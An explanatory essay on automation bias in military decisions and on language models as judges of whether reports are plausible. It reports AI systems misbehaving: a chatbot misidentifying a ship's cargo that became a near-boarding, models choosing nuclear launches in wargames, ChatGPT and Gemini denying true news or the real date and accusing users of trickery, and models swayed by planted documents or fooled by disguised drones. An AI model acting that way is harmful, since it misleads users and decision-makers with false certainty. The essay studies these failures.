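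Military staff can treat a targeting system similarly. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a report by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected Hamas members, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. At that rate, an officer who approved everything would be right nine times in ten and catch none of the errors.

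### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking Iranian F-14 fighter. The Navy's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked properly. Its recordings showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but several of the crew believed it was descending towards them. A former naval officer told the American Homefront Project (2025) that the people watching the display thought they saw the aircraft diving at their ship.

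The ship was already fighting Iranian gunboats, intelligence had warned of a possible attack around the American holiday weekend, and the aircraft had taken off from an airfield that both airliners and fighters used. Then an operator reported a military identification code. The code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at the airfield, because he had left his equipment pointing there after the airliner took off.

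From then on, crew members interpreted new information to fit an attack. Fogarty's report calls this "scenario fulfillment" and describes an "unconscious distortion of data". An operator looked for the flight in a list of airline schedules and missed it. The crew took the aircraft's failure to answer radio warnings as a hostile sign, although an airline crew might not have known that the warnings were for them.

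Petrov received a false output, and he found the scenario it implied hard to believe. Judging by plausibility misled the crew of the Vincennes, who were expecting an attack. Their altitude readings were correct, but the crew misread them because they implied an ordinary airliner.

The captain of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, was watching the same aircraft and judged it was not a threat. According to Fogarty's report, his reasons included the aircraft's course, its lack of radar signals and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Besides being more sceptical, he asked what an attacking F-14 would have to do and compared that with what he could see. It must also have helped that he was not in a gun battle at the time.

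The displays on the Vincennes showed an aircraft's altitude as a number, so an operator had to remember earlier readings to know whether it was climbing. This takes a few seconds in a calm room, but under fire, relying on memory allowed the crew to see the trend they expected.

### The Patriot batteries, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three people aboard. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

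The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of Tornado ZG710 (2004) found that the missile battery's software used criteria for an anti-radiation missile that were too broad. Engineers had based them on weapons from around the world instead of the threat from Iraq. The aircraft's friendly identification signal had probably failed, and the crew of the battery had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to recognise generic threats but not to identify false alarms.

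The crew could have questioned the report because anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft. An Iraqi aircraft would have had to get close enough to launch one in a sky full of American and British jets. On the fourth day, the crew could not have known that Iraq's air force would not fly at all during the war, but they could have known that an Iraqi air attack was much less likely than a friendly aircraft returning home.

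*Patriot System Performance* (Defense Science Board, 2005), a report by a panel that advises the Pentagon, points out that even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen, because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The batteries engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had misclassified a friendly aircraft as a missile once per million observations, three million observations would have produced three false missile reports alongside the nine real ones, and a quarter of the reports would have been wrong.

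A crew that had tested the software against simulated missiles would probably have seen it do well almost every time, because the tests contained many missiles and few friendly aircraft. In the war, friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles. The Board also found that the system worked largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust it. That trust makes sense during a barrage of missiles but is dangerous when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

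### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Shortly before 2 a.m. local time on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 jets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected. The second missed by one or two plane lengths. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the ships that night, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for more cruise missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes extensively from the Navy's investigation, released a year later.

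Several systems that could have corrected the mistake were unreliable. The cruiser's Identification Friend or Foe equipment, which sends a coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, had been failing on and off, and the people on duty did not know it was not working. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had also failed repeatedly. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing.

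The crew treated the absence of a friendly signal as a sign of a missile, but faulty equipment would have shown no signal whether the contact was a friendly jet or a missile. Station HYPO's blog article *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* describes how the cruiser detected the jet again after the helicopter operation and mistook it for an incoming missile. The radar gap probably made things worse, because a contact that a crew has followed for an hour is easier to recognise than one that suddenly appears.

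Air Force Times reports that observers on the Gettysburg also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. If that had been true, a missile would have been the obvious explanation. But the contacts themselves were evidence that it was false. Suppose an operator is 95% sure that every jet is back. If so, there is a 1% chance of a missile appearing on the approach to the carrier in the next few minutes. If the operator is wrong, a returning jet is almost certain to appear there. The odds of a missile are then:

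(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 1) = 0.19, or a probability of about 16%

These numbers are invented, and during an attack the chance of a missile would have been higher than 1%. Starting from 10%, the probability that the target was a missile would be about 66%. Firing would still carry a one in three chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft, even though the belief had seemed 95% certain. The operators could have asked the carrier whether any jets were still in the air.

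An operator on the ship may have identified one jet from its radar emissions, according to the blog Station HYPO, but apparently reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer system. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes the official finding that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting but did not give "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or commander is making a mistake.

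People find it harder to speak up among strangers. The Gettysburg had been with the rest of the group for only seven of the previous 45 days, and took no part in planning the air strikes the jets were returning from. The investigation called the captain's decision wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him. But it also found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it, so he was not aware of all the information available on the ship.

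After the first missile, an aircrew radioed "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the officer supervising the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Only an almost immediate order could have prevented the second launch, because the two launches came within about a minute of each other.

CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports a later mistake of this kind, in which an American pilot ejected on 4 December 2026 because of what the military called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

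### The report about a Chinese ship, 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the error for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

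*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes CNN's account. An analyst in a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, drawing on public information and classified signals intelligence. The analyst then had AI write up the result in the usual format for intelligence reports. Officials did not look closely at where the claim had come from until armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air. An extract from CNN's story in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) places that review just before the planned operation.

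CNN relied on four anonymous sources. A Pentagon official declined to discuss the episode with Europa Press but said the department was committed to "rigorous verification" of all intelligence (*EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia*, 2026).

Keating thinks the case looks like a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, though nobody has said publicly what contrary evidence the analyst had. It fits the officers who prepared the boarding less well, because they apparently did not realise that a chatbot had identified the cargo. They trusted the report because it looked like every other intelligence report. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at Stanford, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question where their data came from, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing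 less of the source.

Keating confirms that there is no public account of how the error came to light, so it is not known who first doubted the report or why. Someone may have thought it odd that China would ship such material through a war zone that the US Navy was watching, which would make this a successful plausibility check. Or a planner may have asked for the source as a routine step before sending people aboard, in which case the report's content did not prompt the question. This case should therefore not count as evidence for either kind of check.

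Judging whether the scenario was plausible would have required its details. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying or where it was going. A delivery to Iran in wartime would have been a huge risk for China, but American analysts had thought the same of the Soviet Union putting missiles in Cuba, and it did so anyway. Checking the source was a better test because it could settle the question without anyone guessing what Beijing might do.

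### Training and displays that improved judgement

In the Chinese case, a note on the report that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have prompted the same questions days earlier. Evidence on displays suggests that such details can help if they separate strong outputs from weak ones. *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared an ordinary alarm with one that showed how likely each alert was to be true. People with the graded alarm complied with alarms and trusted the system more, and they performed better at both responding to alerts and doing a second task at the same time.

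Some participants could also check an alert against the raw data, as the missile-warning crews of 1979 had done with their satellites and radars. This improved their responses with either type of alarm. With the ordinary alarm, but not the graded one, it also made them worse at the second task, presumably because they spent time checking everything.

*Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared a hospital that divided its drug interaction warnings into levels of severity with one that displayed them all the same way. Doctors accepted 29% of the warnings at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most severe warnings, the figures were 100% and 34%, but the first hospital's system did not let doctors override those warnings. The difference for moderately severe warnings, also 29% against 10%, is better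 evidence about the doctors' own judgement, although higher acceptance is an improvement only if the warnings were right.

Training helps most when people experience the machine's failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, but checking more did not guarantee that they would catch an error. The Patriot crews had no such experience of false alarms. The Pakistani doctors were misled by wrong advice despite 20 hours of AI training, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it is unclear whether the training helped.

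Another approach is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made users commit to a decision first, wait for the advice or ask for it. Users followed wrong advice less often than when the system just showed its recommendation with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, which makes it harder to persuade a busy crew to use one.

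The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis problems and started 15 training initiatives since the Gettysburg incident, according to TWZ. These figures measure effort, not whether crews have become better at telling friend from foe. To find out, the Navy would have to test crews on scenarios that contain both, including friendly aircraft whose identification equipment has failed.

After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the US Navy funded research that came close to teaching officers to reject an assessment because the situation it implied was implausible. *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) describes training in which naval officers built a story around their assessment of a contact. If they judged an aircraft hostile, for example, the story included where it came from, why it was attacking now and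 what it should do next. The officers then looked for evidence that did not fit the story, and for assumptions they had made to explain that evidence away. In one exercise, the instructor told them that an infallible crystal ball had shown their assessment to be wrong, and they had to explain how the same evidence could have come about.

Officers who took the training identified more conflicting evidence and thought of more alternative explanations, and their assessments tended to agree more closely with an expert's. The scenarios were written or simulated, and the officers had more time and less fear than the crew of the Vincennes. But the method directly addresses that crew's mistake, because an officer who had asked what an attacking F-14 should do next would have had a reason to check the altitude again.

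## Language models as judges of whether a report makes sense

A crew under fire has little time to ask what an attacking aircraft should do next, so some researchers have given this kind of question to a language model. Usually, software converts another system's detections into text, and the language model judges from that text whether the situation is normal. The language model uses general knowledge, such as where working traffic lights are found, and doesn't need access to the detection system's inner workings.

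### The truck carrying traffic lights

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) starts from two real failures of Tesla cars. In one, a car's display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car because a truck ahead was carrying traffic lights that were switched off. In the other, a car braked suddenly for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard.

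In both cases, the object detector arguably identified the lights and the sign correctly, and the mistake was treating them as signals the car had to obey. Elhafsi and colleagues call such a scene a semantic anomaly, an unusual combination of individually familiar things. Ordinary error detectors tend to miss these scenes because they look for strange images or for uncertainty in the object detector. A traffic light on a truck may look normal, and the object detector may identify it correctly and confidently.

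Their monitor checked the view from a simulated car twice a second:

1. OWL-ViT, an object detector that can search for anything described in words, listed the objects in the image with short phrases such as "near the road".
2. Software put the list into a prompt that gave the language model the role of the car's fault monitor and included a worked example.
3. The language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, answered four questions about each object: whether it was a common sight, whether it could influence the car, whether the car could drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre.
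4. The model labelled each object, and then the whole scene, as normal or anomalous.

The worked example included a pedestrian with a bright green balloon, which counted as an anomaly because the car might mistake it for a green light.

The researchers ran 69 drives in CARLA, a driving simulator. Twenty had only ordinary stop signs or traffic lights. Of the rest, 16 had a picture of a stop sign, 18 had a truck carrying a traffic light, and 15 had something out of place in the next lane, such as an elephant or a boat. The table compares the language model with two ordinary error detectors.

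| Monitor | Anomalies detected | Normal observations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% |
| Language model given correct descriptions of the scene | 100% | 8% |
| Detector of unusual-looking images | 48% | 21% |
| Detector of uncertainty in the object detector | 30% | 7% |

The scoring overstates how well all four monitors detect anomalies. The researchers counted an anomaly as detected if the monitor flagged it at any moment while it was in view, but they counted false alarms image by image. If an anomaly stayed in view for five seconds, a monitor that flagged 22% of images at random would have ten chances to catch it and would succeed 92% of the time. Comparing the language model with the detector of unusual-looking images is a better test, because both were scored the same way. That detector flagged almost as many normal images but found only about half as many anomalies,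 so the language model's knowledge did help.

The false alarms would still make this monitor unusable in a real car. At two images a second, a 22% false alarm rate means about 26 false alarms a minute, and correct descriptions would only reduce that to about ten. On ordinary drives past traffic lights, the monitor flagged 46% of the images.

### Where the errors came from

Many of the errors began with an incorrect description of the scene. OWL-ViT sometimes reported an ordinary stop sign as an image of a stop sign on a billboard when there was no billboard. The language model's judgment was then sensible for the scene described, but not for the actual one. Correct descriptions eliminated all the missed anomalies and nearly two-thirds of the false alarms.

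The language model made mistakes too. It once flagged "a building by the road" because the building might block the car's view, though it did not flag the same phrase in other scenes. It also judged a stop sign on a billboard to be normal, reasoning that a self-driving car should be able to recognise and obey stop signs. Both verdicts reversed when the researchers listed the same objects in a different order. The monitor was therefore inconsistent, since the order contained no information about the road.

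A short phrase can also be ambiguous. The model flagged "house on the sidewalk" because it interpreted the phrase as a house blocking the way.

Elhafsi and colleagues then tested whether the monitor could catch mistakes by the car's own object detector. On ordinary drives, it raised a warning for 9% of the detector's errors and for 42% of the cases with no error, so a warning was weak evidence that the detector was right. This isn't surprising, because the language model was given OWL-ViT's description and not the output of the car's detector, which a monitor needs in order to catch that detector's mistakes.

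Another experiment shows that what looks confusing to a person may not be what makes a robot fail. A simulated robot arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls while an extra object lay on the table. The language model flagged 86% of the objects that resembled a block or bowl and 16% of those that did not, which was close to human judgement. But among the episodes with a look-alike object, the arm failed in 52% of those the model flagged and 68% of those it didn't. The model left only 34 of these episodes unflagged, so the difference may be chance, but the flags clearly did not predict failure. The arm often failed for no obvious reason, even with nothing extra on the table.

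### Twelve real driving failures

Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, applied a similar design to photographs of 12 situations that had caused real self-driving systems to fail. Four language models read the same descriptions and gave a confidence that each scene was an anomaly. These are five of the scenes:

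| Scene | Mixtral 8x7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Nemotron 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck carrying inactive traffic lights | 85% | 60% | 18% | 85% |
| Stop signs printed on the back of a truck | 90% | 14% | 45% | 95% |
| Advertisement showing cyclists on the back of a vehicle | 5% | 10% | 6% | 90% |
| Officer directing traffic by hand | 85% | 5% | 82% | 10% |
| Picture of a road on a panel blocking the real road | 90% | 90% | 85% | 95% |

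The models gave similar answers about the panel but widely varying ones about the other scenes. Nemotron, the largest of them, gave the truck with the traffic lights only 18%.

Loukas and colleagues conclude that language models are feasible and valuable as monitors, but their test was too easy to support this. The researchers had included the anomalies in the list of phrases that the object detector searched for, such as "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights", so they had already done the hardest part, noticing what is odd about an unexpected scene. All 12 scenes were anomalies, so a program that called everything an anomaly would have got a perfect score. Llama had the highest confidence most often, but that could just mean it tended to label any scene an anomaly.

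Much stronger models are now available, and many accept images directly, which Elhafsi and colleagues had suggested as a remedy for poor descriptions. Accepting images also means that someone can fool the judge with a picture.

### Birds, civilian drones and intruders

*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) tested this in a simulated air defence game. Four defending drones protected an area from four intruders, while a bird and two civilian drones flew through the same airspace. A defender that hit any contact was lost, so chasing a bird wasted a defender. About once a second, a language model received a picture of each contact with its position and velocity, and decided which contacts to pursue. In some teams one model commanded all four defenders. In others each defender had its own model, and an auction assigned the tasks.

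The models' prompt stated that not every contact was an intruder. A model could drop a contact by assigning no defender to it or by setting the value of chasing it to zero. Identifying the intruders from the pictures was harder than separating military aircraft from toys, because one of the intruders was a commercial drone carrying a grenade.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did this well. When each defender had its own model, it dropped birds in 100% of its answers, civilian drones in 91% and intruders in only 1%. As commander, it sent a defender after a harmless contact in 2 of the 361 rounds in which it saw one. It lost no defenders to harmless contacts in either role. Google's cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rarely recognised civilian drones as harmless when each defender had its own model, dropping them in only 3% of its answers. Each of the three teams using it lost three to five of its 20 defenders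 over five games, nearly all to civilian drones.

The researchers then replaced the pictures of the intruders with pictures of drones built from stuffed birds, and changed nothing else. In a further round, they added one sentence to the prompt: "Some red intruders may be disguised as birds." The table gives the results for GPT-6.1 Sol.

| Picture of the intruders | Intruders dropped, one model per defender | Intruders dropped, single commander | Intruders destroyed out of 20 (one model per defender / commander) |
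|---|---|---|---|
| Attack drones | 1% | 16% | 20 / 14 |
| Bird drones | 59% | 61% | 4 / 2 |
| Bird drones, with the warning | 0% | 25% | 14 / 14 |

Before the disguise, a defender's own model was 100 times as likely to drop a bird as an intruder, so its decision to drop a contact was excellent evidence that the contact was harmless. With the disguise, that ratio fell to about 1.7, assuming the model still dropped every real bird. The disguise could weaken this evidence more for the better model, because it exploited the model's ability to recognise birds.

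The pictures contained clues that something was wrong. Two of the bird drones were in a person's hand and one stood on an office desk, where nothing flying towards a defended area would be. But the models may have treated the pictures as reference images, in which case the desk would not have seemed strange. The velocities were a better clue, since the intruders often flew faster than any bird or civilian drone in the game could. Most teams dropped these fast intruders less often than slow ones, but each of the five teams still dropped or gave low priority to between 10% and 56% of them.

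The warning worked because it made a picture of a bird weaker evidence that the object was harmless, so the models had to look at something else, such as speed. But the warning named the exact trick, which a real defender might not know in advance. It also helped Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite much less, and as commander that model still dropped 42% of the disguised intruders. Before relying on such a warning, a defender would want to know how many real birds it causes the models to chase.

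These percentages are rough, because each team played only five games under each condition and the decisions within a game depend on one another. Ullah and colleagues report them without confidence intervals. The simulation also paused while the models answered, which took a median of 2.0 seconds for the cheaper model and 5.7 for the better one. A car at 100 km/h travels about 160 metres in 5.7 seconds. Loukas and colleagues describe a 2024 design by Sinha and others that reduces this problem. A fast classifier compares each scene with earlier ones, and a slower language model assesses only those that look unfamiliar.

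### Probable, improbable and impossible

A judge of plausibility must also distinguish rare events from impossible ones. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined whether language models represent this difference internally. It used four categories, illustrated by ways to chill a drink. Chilling it with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday inconceivable, because the sentence makes no sense.

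A language model processes a sentence as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers gave models pairs of sentences that differed in category, such as one probable and one impossible, and recorded the activations at the final full stop. They subtracted one from the other and averaged the differences over many pairs:

direction = average of (activations for the probable sentence − activations for the impossible sentence)

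To classify a new pair, they multiplied each sentence's activations by this direction, number by number, and added up the results. The sentence with the higher total should be the probable one. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method did at least as well as comparing the probability the model assigned to each sentence's wording, and sometimes far better. In smaller models the results were mixed.

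The researchers then compared the models with people. They fitted a simple statistical model that used the activations to predict what share of people would call an event possible, testing it on events left out of the fitting. These are some results for Google's Gemma-2-9B:

| Event | People who called it possible | Prediction from activations | Prediction from the probability of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
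| Cleaning a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Staying awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Staying awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The activations followed human opinion fairly closely, even where people disagreed. The probability of the wording was almost the same for five hours without sleep as for five years. Lepori and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that changing the activations along these directions changes what a model writes, so the information seems to affect its behaviour.

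This is encouraging for everyday absurdities, such as a working traffic light on a moving truck, but less useful for a missile warning. The distinction between improbable and impossible was the last to appear as the models grew and trained, and even that is too coarse. A five-missile attack is certainly possible, and an operator needs to know whether 1% or 20% of real attacks are like that. A model that agrees with people can also share their mistakes. In 1973, a model that shared the opinions of Israeli analysts would have judged an Egyptian attack improbable.

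### Whether models reason well about strategy

Most of the evidence on strategy comes from studies that ask models what a government should do. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) contains 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. In one, an enemy's conventional attacks have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal. The model advises that country and must choose one of five options: not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. The researchers produced 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences that increased the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order.

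All five answers matched on 43% of the escalation prompts, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is far more agreement than guessing would produce. But on 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in at least one run and a non-nuclear option in another. Someone who asked only once would not see this variation, as with the free-form military advice that Shrivastava and colleagues sampled.

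The models also chose nuclear options more often for some countries than others, on average in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Most of these were threats, since the models chose actual nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers. Differences between countries could be a good sign, because judging whether an attack is plausible requires knowing who would be making it. In a small set of longer answers, a quarter of those about China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But the benchmark doesn't define correct answers or include human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether the 31% reflects good judgement about North Korea or a stereotype.

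*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that a model's recommendation can depend on the language. Nine models advised the fictional country Alpha on its last move in a board game against another fictional country, Beta. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons. A launch would guarantee victory with no retaliation, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics.

When Alpha was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of runs in English and 13% in Japanese when Alpha was winning, but in every run in French and Portuguese. Five other models launched in most runs in every language.

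Touchent then gave Claude Sonnet the version in which Alpha was winning and told it which language to reason in:

| Language of the prompt | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Japanese | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The language of the reasoning made more difference than the language of the prompt. A poor translation cannot explain the fall from 93% to 37%, because the English prompt was the same in both columns. The instruction to reason in English also had a large effect by itself, since without it the model had launched in only 40% of runs. Neither change gave the model any new information about Alpha or Beta.

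Settings can have large effects too. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had a small model, Mistral-7B, play eight countries in a 14-day wargame. Nearly eliminating the randomness in its answers reduced its average escalation score by 48%, and adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation reduced it by 57%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. I think the results give as much reason for caution, because a lower escalation score is an improvement only if escalation was the wrong response, and a model that escalates less when instructed to might also respond too weakly to a real attack.

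*King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), from King's College London, summarises simulations with three leading models. Some of the most alarming results were partly due to the game's rules. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that the game randomly made some moves more extreme than the model had chosen. This turned two of GPT-5.2's moves into full-scale nuclear war. Only one such war was deliberate, and Gemini started it.

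Advising a government also differs from predicting what one will do. A model might launch in a board game it has been told to win and still correctly predict that real governments hardly ever launch. Neither the benchmark nor the language study tests whether a model can recognise a false alarm, because both present the facts of the crisis as true and test how the model responds to them. The benchmark also has no option to ask for more information.

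### What a test of false alarms would need

No published experiment seems to have measured how well language models distinguish true attack warnings from false ones. *AI nuclear integration*, a study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closest. It gave 113 people a crisis scenario resembling Petrov's, in which an AI system reported that an enemy nuclear attack was likely but the early-warning data suggested otherwise. A second experiment gave the task to two language models in 60 runs. The author concludes that the research supports experts' worries that AI advice could be destabilising even when a person makes the decision.

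That situation tests whether someone will follow an AI system against the evidence. It cannot show whether the same person or model would believe a true warning, since anyone who disbelieved every alarm would pass. Models do sometimes reject true news, so a full test would need at least four kinds of case:

| | The report looks implausible | The report looks plausible |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A few missiles from one base, as in 1983 | A mass attack, as in 1979 |
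| Real attack | A small first strike meant to blind radars | A mass attack that several sensors detect |

If equal numbers of strange reports were true and false, a judge that rejected them all would be right half the time. To do better, it would have to use other evidence, such as whether the radars were working and whether missiles could have reached the radars' field of view yet.

The researchers would also need correct answers, and history has too few real cases to provide them. A simulator could generate the reports from fixed rates of attacks, faults and sensor failures. If the researchers gave the model those rates, they could compare its estimate with the answer from Bayes' rule. In the invented crisis from earlier, a report of five missiles should produce an estimate of 2%, or 28% if limited strikes are more common. A model that gave the same answer under both assumptions would be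 relying on a stock claim about how wars start. In another version, the model would supply its own rates, so the researchers could examine its opinions about strategy separately from its arithmetic.

Petrov's story is a particular problem because it must appear many times in the models' training data. A model that reads about five missiles and a nervous officer may simply recall how the story ended, so the researchers should change the countries, numbers and sensors, and include versions in which the small attack is real.

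The model should be able to accept the report, reject it or hold, and to spend limited time requesting more evidence. Some of the available requests should be useless, such as one for data from a radar that could not have detected anything yet. Each case should also appear several times, in different languages and with the evidence in different orders, because such changes reversed verdicts in the driving and launch studies.

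A hundred true and a hundred false reports would be enough for a first test. If a model correctly accepted 80% of the true ones, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points. Trained officers should judge the same cases both alone and with the model's advice, since a model that is usually right could still make officers worse at judging the cases it gets wrong.

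## When models disbelieve true reports or real surroundings

A judge that rejects every strange report will also reject the true ones. Language models have already rejected true news stories in public. Most of their knowledge comes from text that ends at a certain date, called the training cutoff, so their judgments of plausibility depend largely on the world before then.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

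On 3 January 2026, American forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A few hours later, Wired asked several chatbots about it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) quotes ChatGPT's reply: "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search engine, also denied it. According to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

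The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a training cutoff of September 2024, so its training data could not mention the raid whether or not it had happened. The lack of any mention therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1 and was no reason to doubt the report. ChatGPT also suggested reasons the user might be confused, including "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation", but these would explain away any surprising report, true or false.

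CJR blames the wrong answers on the software that decides when a chatbot should search the web, whereas Wired called them "expected behavior" for models with old training data. Chatbots use this software because searches take time and computing power. When CJR's colleagues at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. The model is unlikely to have changed in two days. Claude and Google's chatbot also gave correct answers, which supports CJR's view because it suggests that the news was already available on the day of the wrong answers.

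Perplexity's spokesman told Wired that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, the flag led the system to spend less computing power on the answer. If the question's strange premise caused the flag, the system gave the report less scrutiny because it was implausible, when an implausible report should have received more.

The chatbots' failure to search still doesn't explain why they were so certain. Suppose there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a capture between the training cutoff and the question, and people are 200 times as likely to ask about the capture as a fact if it happened than if it didn't. The question alone would then raise the probability that it happened to about 17%. That is too low to accept the report, but far too high to deny it when a search takes seconds.

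### Gemini 3 and the year

In November 2025, a day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could not persuade it that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model had training data only through 2024 and at first had no internet connection. It accused Karpathy of trickery. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that the model dismissed his attempts to prove the date. Once it could search the web, it accepted the date and apologised.

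An earlier model had a similar problem. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes how the model blamed correct 2025 dates on a faulty computer clock. When the poster questioned this, the model apologised for its error, but then described 3 April 2025 as about a year away.

Search results do not always remove a model's doubt. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a February 2026 blog post, gives examples of Gemini 3's reasoning after a search. Asked who led the Department of War, it correctly named Pete Hegseth, but it wrote in its reasoning that the 2026 dates and the references to a second Trump term suggested "alternate reality or satire". On another question, it concluded that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that someone was testing it. The post says the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but first spent a lot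 of time on elaborate hypotheticals.

This kind of doubt is hard to correct because every true report about 2026 mentions events after the cutoff. If mentioning those events counts against a report, more reports will not help. Ten newspapers that agree would normally be strong evidence, but if someone has invented the whole scenario, the same person wrote all ten, so the other nine add little to the first.

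The model was also wrong to start from the assumption that it was 2024, because Google didn't release Gemini 3 to the public until November 2025. Developers generally release models months after the training data ends, and people keep using them after release. A model should therefore expect the date to be later than its training data suggests, and some news to surprise it. One reader of the blog post compared the model to a person who has spent many months in a cave, and suggested explaining the situation to models during training.

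### When a document contradicts what a model knows

A model that accepted every unfamiliar claim would also be unreliable. *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested how five leading models respond to documents that contradict their correct answers. From 150 exam questions on psychology, economics and health, the researchers kept 86 that were suitable and that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. A language model then wrote documents arguing for a wrong answer to each question, some styled as social-media posts and others as encyclopedia or scientific articles.

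In a multiple-choice test, the models usually chose the wrong answer that the document supported. They also did so on one of two existing question sets, but less often on the other, which contained obviously false claims. Across all three sets, only about a third of answers mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's prior knowledge.

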